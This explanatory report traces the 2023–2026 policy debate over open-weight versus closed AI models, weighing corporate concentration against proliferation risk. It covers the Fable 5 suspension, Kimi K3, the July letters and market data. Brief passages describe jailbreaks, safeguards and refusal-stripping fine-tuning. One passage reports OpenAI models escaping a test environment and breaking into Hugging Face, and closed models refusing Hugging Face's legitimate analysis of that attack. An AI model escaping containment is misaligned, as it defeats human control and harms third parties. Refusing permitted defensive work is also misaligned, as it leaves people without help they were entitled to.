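# Decentralizing AI to limit corporate power, and the proliferation risks of doing so

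## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

Decentralizing AI means spreading the ability to run, change and build powerful AI models beyond the few companies that make the strongest ones. Decentralizers want more models that anyone can download and more publicly owned computing, so that a handful of firms do not control the technology. Restrictors say that spreading the strongest models gives more people dangerous abilities and makes a model with unintended goals harder to contain. Researchers, companies and governments have argued over this since 2023.

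Much of the dispute is about what a developer should do with a model after training it. Suppose a company has just finished a model that writes software, finds security flaws and answers hard questions in biology. The model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training sets and that determine what the model produces from any input. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it. The company can publish the file, or it can keep the file on its own servers and sell access through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other firms' programs send requests. In the summer of 2026, two developers made these opposite choices within weeks of each other.

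On 9 June the US company Anthropic began selling access to Claude Fable 5 without releasing its weights. Customers could query the model and build products on it, but could not copy it or run it on their own machines. Anthropic stored their data for 30 days to study attempts to get round its restrictions, and it could change or withdraw the service at any time. The government could also restrict access to the model through the company. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the restrictions, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. The company complied with the order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the grounds.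 The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and had published its weights, a 1.56-terabyte file, by 27 July. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the blogger Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter. The licence on the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone run, modify and redistribute it free of charge, but a business that hosts it for others needs a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes $20 million in a year. Moonshot does not see what people do with copies on their own machines and cannot stop them by closing an account. If it corrects a flaw,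 the correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

If a government wanted Kimi K3 gone, no company could switch it off everywhere. The government could press hosting sites to remove the file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, think such removals are a real barrier to casual wrongdoers but do not stop motivated ones, because copies survive elsewhere. The government could also take action against the firms involved. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, while Beijing was weighing export limits of its own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published,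 but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Developers can't be divided neatly into open and closed. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that 51% of the 96 models it tracks are open in some way, and OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept those of GPT-3 closed in 2020 and published those of gpt-oss in 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out early in the debate that a company selling access to a model can publish it later but cannot take it back once published. Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked, though Bengio's team knew of no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025.

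### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Between the two, a developer may let customers adjust a closed model on its servers, or may offer gated access, which lets selected or verified users work with a powerful model without releasing its weights. For example, Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, but Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

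People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", but open-source AI is a stricter standard, under which the developer releases the training code and either the training data or a full account of it, as well as the weights. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, said that with weights alone, a user can run a model privately but cannot see how its makers built it or why it behaves as it does. He called this "open distribution" rather than an open model. For his institute, open source requires that outsiders be able to test, reproduce and challenge the work.

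Kimi K3 falls on the open-distribution side of that line. NVIDIA's catalogue lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed, and the licence puts conditions on large hosting businesses. Moonshot calls the model "open weight", while the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) calls it "open-source".

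The two standards serve different purposes. A researcher who wants to know how training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, one of Landay's examples, needs the data. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on site needs only the weights, as does someone who wants to remove a model's refusals. The comparison with software is also loose. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that programmers know what a program's source code is, but it is unclear whether an AI model's dataset or its weights should count as its source code.

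### Altering, imitating and guarding a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and it takes far less computing than the original training. It can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but the model's developer can oversee or forbid it.

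Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so competitors can gain some of a closed model's ability from its answers. The technique is common, but the parties disagree about where legitimate use ends. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open-weights letter that a group of companies issued that July, asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Anthropic wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation.

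Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers (smaller AI systems that check exchanges and block those that look harmful) and analysed patterns of use afterwards. A company can also ban an account. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The classifiers and monitoring run separately on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the weights gets neither unless they set up something similar. Safeguards on closed models fail too. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past them, often an unusual prompt, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can at present make a model fully resistant. Even so, in June the company was able to build a new filter and apply it to every user at once.

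### The layers of the industry

A model is one part of a stack. Basdevant and colleagues, writing after a meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, put chips and other infrastructure at the bottom of the stack, datasets, code and weights in the middle, and the product that people use on top. Compute means the chips and data centres together. Public compute is computing capacity that a public body funds or owns and offers to researchers, small firms or public services. The decentralizers' two main remedies apply to different parts of the stack.

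| Layer | What it supplies | Do open weights touch it? | Does public compute touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that train and run models | No | Only as a buyer |
| Data centres | Buildings, power and networks for the chips | No | Yes, directly |
| Data | The material a model learns from | No, unless the developer publishes it as well | Not by itself |
| Models | Weights and the code around them | Yes, directly | Indirectly, if users train models on it |
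| Distribution | The applications, APIs and cloud services that reach users | In part: rival firms can host the same model | Only if the public body also runs a service |

Open weights give a university a model but no machines to run it on. This hardly matters for small models. A contributor to Tech Policy Press notes that the sharing site Hugging Face hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. But a model with a 1.56-terabyte file needs far more hardware. Basdevant and colleagues warned in 2024 that openness does not necessarily solve the problem of concentrated access to processors, because adapting a large model still takes substantial investment in them. An essay on Lawfare compares Chinese open weights in developing countries to the subsidized telecom equipment of an earlier decade, arguing that the model is nearly free but the components needed to use it cost far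 more.

Public compute has the opposite gap, since it supplies machines but users must still find or train a model. It also has to be large to matter at the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants a research commons with both frontier-scale compute and access to state-of-the-art models, but concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

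### Three dangers under one word

The two camps often mean different things by "risk", so whether openness is "safer" depends on which risk the speaker has in mind. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They treat loss of control as a malfunction and do not give concentration of power its own chapter. Landay considers concentration of power the chief risk of closed models. In one paragraph, the signatories of the July letter group security breaches and misuse of closed models with weak competition and dependence on a few providers.

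Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI model that does what they ask. Proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to actors who could not otherwise have had them, makes misuse more likely because more people can attempt it. Wider access also helps defenders, and the term offence-defence balance refers to whether attackers or defenders gain more. The balance may differ by field. The signatories of the letter stress that defenders of computer networks need models comparable to the attackers'. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, worries that biology will favour the attacker, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defence takes years to put in place.

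Analysts often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Marginal risk depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the lag is four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

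A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop it. This could happen without anyone intending harm, even inside a single company that has not released the model's weights. Publishing the weights changes who would have to notice the problem and how many copies they would have to deal with.

Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or states control AI and what it makes possible. This can cause harm even if the model works exactly as intended and its owner breaks no law. Landay objects that a small number of firms decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values built in. Governments can also exercise this kind of control. In June, a single government order to one company cut off Fable 5 customers around the world. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*,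 published in the *Journal of Democracy* in December 2026, treats the concern as one of political freedom and presents open-weight models as a tool for activists against authoritarian rule. Concentrated power and misuse can also coincide, as when an official with sole command of a powerful system turns it on opponents.

### The two arguments

The decentralizers' case, reduced to its premises, runs as follows.

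1. Power over AI is concentrating in a few hands.
2. Concentrated power of this kind is dangerous.
3. Wider access to models and compute reduces the concentration.

Advocates of decentralizing AI conclude that access should be wider. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) supports the claim that power is concentrating by putting three providers' share of US enterprises' API use in live products at roughly 88%; its author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter. Konwinski grants that many people at the leading laboratories are thoughtful but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system". The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, wrote in 2024 that open weights decentralize market control away from a few large developers.

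The restrictors' case is shorter.

1. Some AI capabilities are dangerous in many hands.
2. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
3. Developers should therefore not release models that have such capabilities.

Restrictors hold stronger or weaker versions of the conclusion in the last line. Amodei wants safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models as a category. Another contributor to Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the state also bans the models that fail them.

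The two sets of premises don't contradict each other, and some people believe both that AI power is dangerously concentrated and that some capabilities are too dangerous to distribute widely. Konwinski takes the prospect of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but still thinks it is a mistake for a few companies to control the frontier. David Evan Harris, whom CSET quotes among the opponents of opening models, thinks it important "that no single entity acts as a gatekeeper" but still objects to unsecured AI. If every premise is true, the two conclusions agree about the many models that lack dangerous capabilities. They conflict when a model would be dangerous in many hands and releasing it would also weaken the control of a few companies.

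## Who has taken which position since 2023, and how have positions moved?

When the public argument began in 2023, no open-weight model came near the best closed one, so few people had to choose between limiting corporate power and preventing proliferation. Advocates of openness were mostly defending existing models, which hardly anyone thought dangerous, while advocates of restriction worried mostly about models that nobody had built yet. As open models improved, several companies and the US government changed their positions, some more than once.

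### 2023: Llama 2 and the first statements

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that the company had done too little to prevent misuse. On 18 July Meta went further and published Llama 2 for anyone to download and use commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission.

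Eight days earlier Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had published the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to governance researchers who wanted governments to set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers. Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model inherently safe because, like a computer, it has too many possible uses. A regulator who wanted guarantees would therefore have to control who holds the weights. The companies and officials who held them could use the full model while everyone else got a restricted product, and Howard thought this imbalance more dangerous than open access. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

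Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, also disagreed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought existing models were far too limited to threaten human survival. He expected people eventually to get most of their information through AI assistants, and did not want a few firms to control what those assistants told them. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would give a few firms that control. Bengio had supported open research throughout his career, but in July 2023 he advised a US Senate subcommittee to limit who has access to powerful AI systems. He did not want companies alone to decide when a model was too dangerous to publish.

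Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, released a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October 2023, the day before the first international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories, including LeCun, accepted that people can abuse open models but pointed out that the same is true of closed ones. They asked governments to help new firms enter the market and to treat openness as a route to safety, because it allows independent research and public scrutiny. Some critics of the large companies already doubted that open models do much to weaken them, including Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who had disputed the idea with two co-authors that August.

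### 2024: Washington chooses to watch

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness on 23 July 2024, in the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that displaced many commercial rivals, and said that wide access would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also acknowledged that openness served Meta's business. Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so giving the weights away cost it little, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform as Meta's phone apps depended on Apple's. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April, he had said that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model gained an ability that it would be irresponsible to give away.

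A week after Zuckerberg's letter, the NTIA published the advice that President Biden had requested in an October 2023 executive order. The agency did not find enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor them by collecting evidence about what the models could do and comparing it with agreed warning signs, then restrict them later if the risks grew. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, were among the civil-society groups that had argued for openness during the review. Lina Khan, who then headed the Federal Trade Commission, also supported open weights in July 2024 as a way for small firms to compete. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Many open-source developers had opposed the bill.

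The argument was soon about China as well. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model. Within days Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

### 2025: OpenAI opens up and Meta draws back

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. US technology shares fell sharply a week later. At the end of January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's first priority. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI suggested that the government consider banning models produced in China.

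The Trump administration supported open models. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 described them as strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. Under the plan, developers would decide whether to publish weights, and the government would help start-ups and academics obtain compute. On 5 August, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models (Yang, 2025, *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China*), but it kept its strongest models closed.

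Zuckerberg, by contrast, was becoming more cautious about open-sourcing models. On 30 July 2025, he wrote in a short essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. That November, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start his own company. When Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, in April 2026, it did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the launch a clean break from the Llama family, which had received a middling reception, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

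Chinese developers came to release many of the leading open-weight models. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed the key open-weight releases of each year. Of the eight from 2023 and 2024, four came from Meta, two from the French company Mistral and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine were Chinese and one, gpt-oss, was American. By 2026, a US restriction on Chinese models would have covered nearly the same models as a restriction on the best open ones.

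### July 2026: Kimi K3 and a fight over a ban

Rumours that the White House might act against Chinese open models had circulated in Washington for weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The day before the launch, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* that American laboratories regarded these models as "essentially stolen goods". Moonshot said Kimi K3 rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Investors grew alarmed, and some policymakers began to talk of a crackdown.

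On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that officials were again weighing limits on Chinese AI. They had considered four measures the year before: putting several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, using the department's supply-chain powers against those laboratories' models, having security agencies issue a public warning, and issuing an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four, but Sriram Krishnan, a leading member of that group, had since left the White House, and the security hawks had gained influence. The sources did not agree that a formal ban was coming. One expected procurement rules and public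 pressure on US companies, and another described a campaign to publicize security flaws in Chinese models while encouraging American open ones.

The day before the Axios story, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios's sources said that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models, but the story did not name the laboratories.

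The administration then separated its complaint about copying from its view of open weights. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, praised ordinary distillation but condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation, and he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

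Nearly 200 start-ups appealed to the White House on 23 July to leave open models alone. Larger companies, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, followed a day later with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its 25 original signatories included chip and computer makers, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the open-model developers Meta, Mistral and Reflection, the security company CrowdStrike, and the non-profits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, observed that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot, and that wider adoption of AI would increase Nvidia's chip sales.

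The signatories presented open weights as the successor to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that downloadable models let a university or small firm build on advanced AI without training it, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. They conceded that open weights carry real risks, but they opposed prohibition and argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft and the other signatories did not promise to publish any of their own models.

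OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that each of them would gain if Washington blocked Chinese rivals. Altman said he was "glad to see" the letter, and OpenAI signed it while TechRadar still listed Google as not having signed. Google signed by the end of the weekend. It had released small open-weight Gemma models since 2024 while keeping its stronger Gemini models closed, so the letter required no change in what it released. OpenAI's position had moved further since its suggestion of March 2025, at least in what it asked of the government. Other companies kept signing, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August. Microsoft put the total at more than 270 the next day, including Amazon, Intel and SpaceX.

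On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members want governments to treat open models as defensive assets. Its founders could cite a recent attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused much of the work as too dangerous, so the company used an open model that it could run itself. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) linked the same incident to the opposite worry, that capable open models are hard to control.

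### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was now the only leading US laboratory that had not signed, and critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he did not think such bans were useful.

He made substantial concessions. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also agreed with them that governments should use targeted measures against improper distillation. He accepted that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition. He thought it would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse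 a model are not legitimate US businesses.

His main concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or to repress their own people. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether they published the weights, and that the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. His second concern was misuse and misalignment, where he thought open weights could carry more risk than closed ones because safeguards are harder to keep on them.

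Amodei disputed two of the letter's claims about safety. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had been a little more careful than this suggests, writing only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they had stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability. Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

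Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement. He said he had held these positions for years. His dispute with the signatories was narrower than the accusations on both sides implied, because nobody in the exchange publicly asked for a general ban. They mainly disagreed over whether the government should be able to require tests before a powerful model's weights are released.

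### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July a different coalition, made up of employees of the leading AI companies, published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They were particularly worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories.

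The statement was about the frontier as a whole rather than open weights, and many people and companies saw no conflict between it and the open-weights letter. Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, although their companies had also backed that letter. The blogger TheZvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Altman, long a leading advocate of fast progress, had been shaken by the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted him as saying that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt to the new capabilities.

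### August to December 2026

In early August the White House completed a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework left out open models, and according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), its text expressly ruled out any reading that would restrict them after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, took this to mean that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that if a handful of closed providers dominated, they might capture their regulators and keep new firms out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concluded that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

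Meta returned to open weights on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published an essay setting the goal of making American open models the best in the world. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interpreted the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

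The larger model followed on 15 October, when Meta announced its release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta built it for coding and multi-step tasks. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face or several cloud services, and Meta says it can run on high-end Apple desktop computers. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and judged it to meet the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Meta now publishes a small and a large current model, and its older Llama models remain in circulation. But it kept the first Muse Spark closed, so its practice fits Zuckerberg's careful wording of 2025 better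 than the broad promise of 2024.

Anthropic became more specific about the danger in late September, when it warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), posed a major risk of cyberattacks. By October, the public fight had become one between Huang and Amodei, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The article also quoted Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thought the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power. Her view is compatible with the argument of a 2023 paper she led, that some highly capable models might be too risky to open-source, at least at first.

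The threatened blacklisting over distillation had not happened by mid-October. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Washington was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but this had not stopped people from downloading its models.

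Two House committees took a harder tone in November. On the 20th, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in American companies. They had sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, from Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and from the food-delivery company DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. The chairmen compared Chinese open models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which small US carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They regard open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence. But their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative, which the July signatories also want. The others concern tracking where Chinese models are in use, sharing information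 about threats, penalizing illicit distillation and setting lasting rules with allies.

At the start of December, the United States had no general ban on open weights, whether American or Chinese. The administration and the House chairmen both wanted strong American open models, and their dispute with Beijing was about copying and dependence. Anthropic still wanted mandatory testing. That month's essay in the *Journal of Democracy* defended open weights on the grounds that they help activists, an argument that had played little part in the July letters.

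### The camps and their divisions

How a company makes money is a fair but imperfect guide to its position. Axios observed in July that chip and infrastructure companies embraced open weights, while laboratories that sell access to their models were more sceptical. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter, and Anthropic, which has a similar business, did not.

On the left, opponents of monopoly such as Khan see open weights as a way for small firms to compete with large ones. Whittaker and her co-authors also opposed concentrated power but doubted that open weights would reduce it. A third group wants to stop the most advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, which would constrain the large closed laboratories first.

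Safety researchers disagree about where the danger lies. Some expect governments to ban open-weight models soon. Simon Hedlin, in an article published in September, says he thinks a ban would be a big mistake because it would leave the world's open models to China. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. The blogger danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, also sees no need for a ban, because open-weight models can't yet improve themselves. He wants governments to stop frontier development instead, because the most advanced systems inside the large laboratories might begin to do so. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

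Critics on the left and safety researchers have seldom debated these points with each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, which is more concerned with injustice and present harms. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", meaning that they did not seriously address the tensions between the two fields.

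| Camp | Main fear | Preferred remedy | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers | A few firms decide who may build with AI | Freedom to publish weights; more compute for small developers | Sell hosting, adaptation and support for open models |
| Chip and cloud firms | Restrictions slow adoption and send customers abroad | Open and closed models side by side; no early limits | More models mean more demand for chips and servers |
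| Closed labs | Misuse, loss of control and copying by rivals | Anthropic: mandatory tests, chip controls and distillation limits. OpenAI and Google: also signed the open-weights letter | Sell access, which cheap open models undercut |
| Anti-monopoly and left critics | Corporate power over work, information and politics | Split: open weights as competition; limits on corporate power itself; or a pause on advanced AI | Little direct interest |
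| Safety researchers | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Split: restrict dangerous weights; fund safer open models; or halt frontier development | Some work for closed labs, others for open-model firms |
| Civil-liberties groups | Censorship, surveillance and control of access | Open models that people can run privately; rules aimed at harmful uses | No models to sell; some take technology-company donations |

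## Do open weights weaken the largest AI companies?

In July 2026 Amodei and the signatories of the open-weights letter agreed that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. Whittaker and her co-authors had argued in 2023 that openness does little to loosen the large companies' hold on the industry. These views could both be correct, since a company can lose customers for one product while the same few companies still control chips, data centres and access to users. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both views. On the one marketplace with good public data, developers have moved most of their traffic to open models, but the closed laboratories have kept growing there too. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has gained from both open and closed models.

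### From a free download to a lower price

Suppose an insurer pays a laboratory that keeps its weights private for a model that sorts claims, and another developer then publishes the weights of a model that does the job about as well. The insurer can run the open model itself or pay a hosting company to run it. Several companies can host the same model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of chips and electricity. The laboratory has to lower its price or risk losing the insurer's business. The insurer can also fine-tune the open model on past claims and keep its customers' records on its own machines.

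This can go wrong at the start, because switching models takes work. The insurer's staff have written prompts, tests and access rules around the old model, and the new one will behave differently. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing work among suppliers. A large enough saving can still make switching worthwhile. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

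Competition among hosts has been vigorous for many models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. But a very large model needs expensive machines, and its licence may limit who can host it, as Kimi K3's does. Even Moonshot, K3's developer, temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because it didn't have enough machines to meet demand.

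Prices don't always fall far either. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but Moonshot priced Kimi K3 much closer to its closed rivals. It charged $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 also tended to write at length, which offset part of the discount. According to Taboga, a standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3, $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 on Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model from the US company xAI, completed the same tests for $640, so customers leaving one large American lab may save the most by switching to another.

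Open weights let buyers adapt a model and keep their data in-house. By August 2026, other developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. But many buyers can't use this freedom, because running and adapting a large model privately requires chips, specialist staff and a way to check the results. An insurer that pays another company to host the model has to trust that company with its records. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier to guarantee service and accept legal liability, which they don't get by downloading a model.

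### What developers use, and what they pay for

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined its usage and price records with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and scores based on users' votes from LMArena. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took nearly 96% of the revenue.

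Quality explained little of that lead. Open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' performance and usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Nagle and Yue found that open models also cost 84% less when weighted by usage, or about a sixth as much. *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood's account of the research, published by MIT, gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, a difference of 87%.

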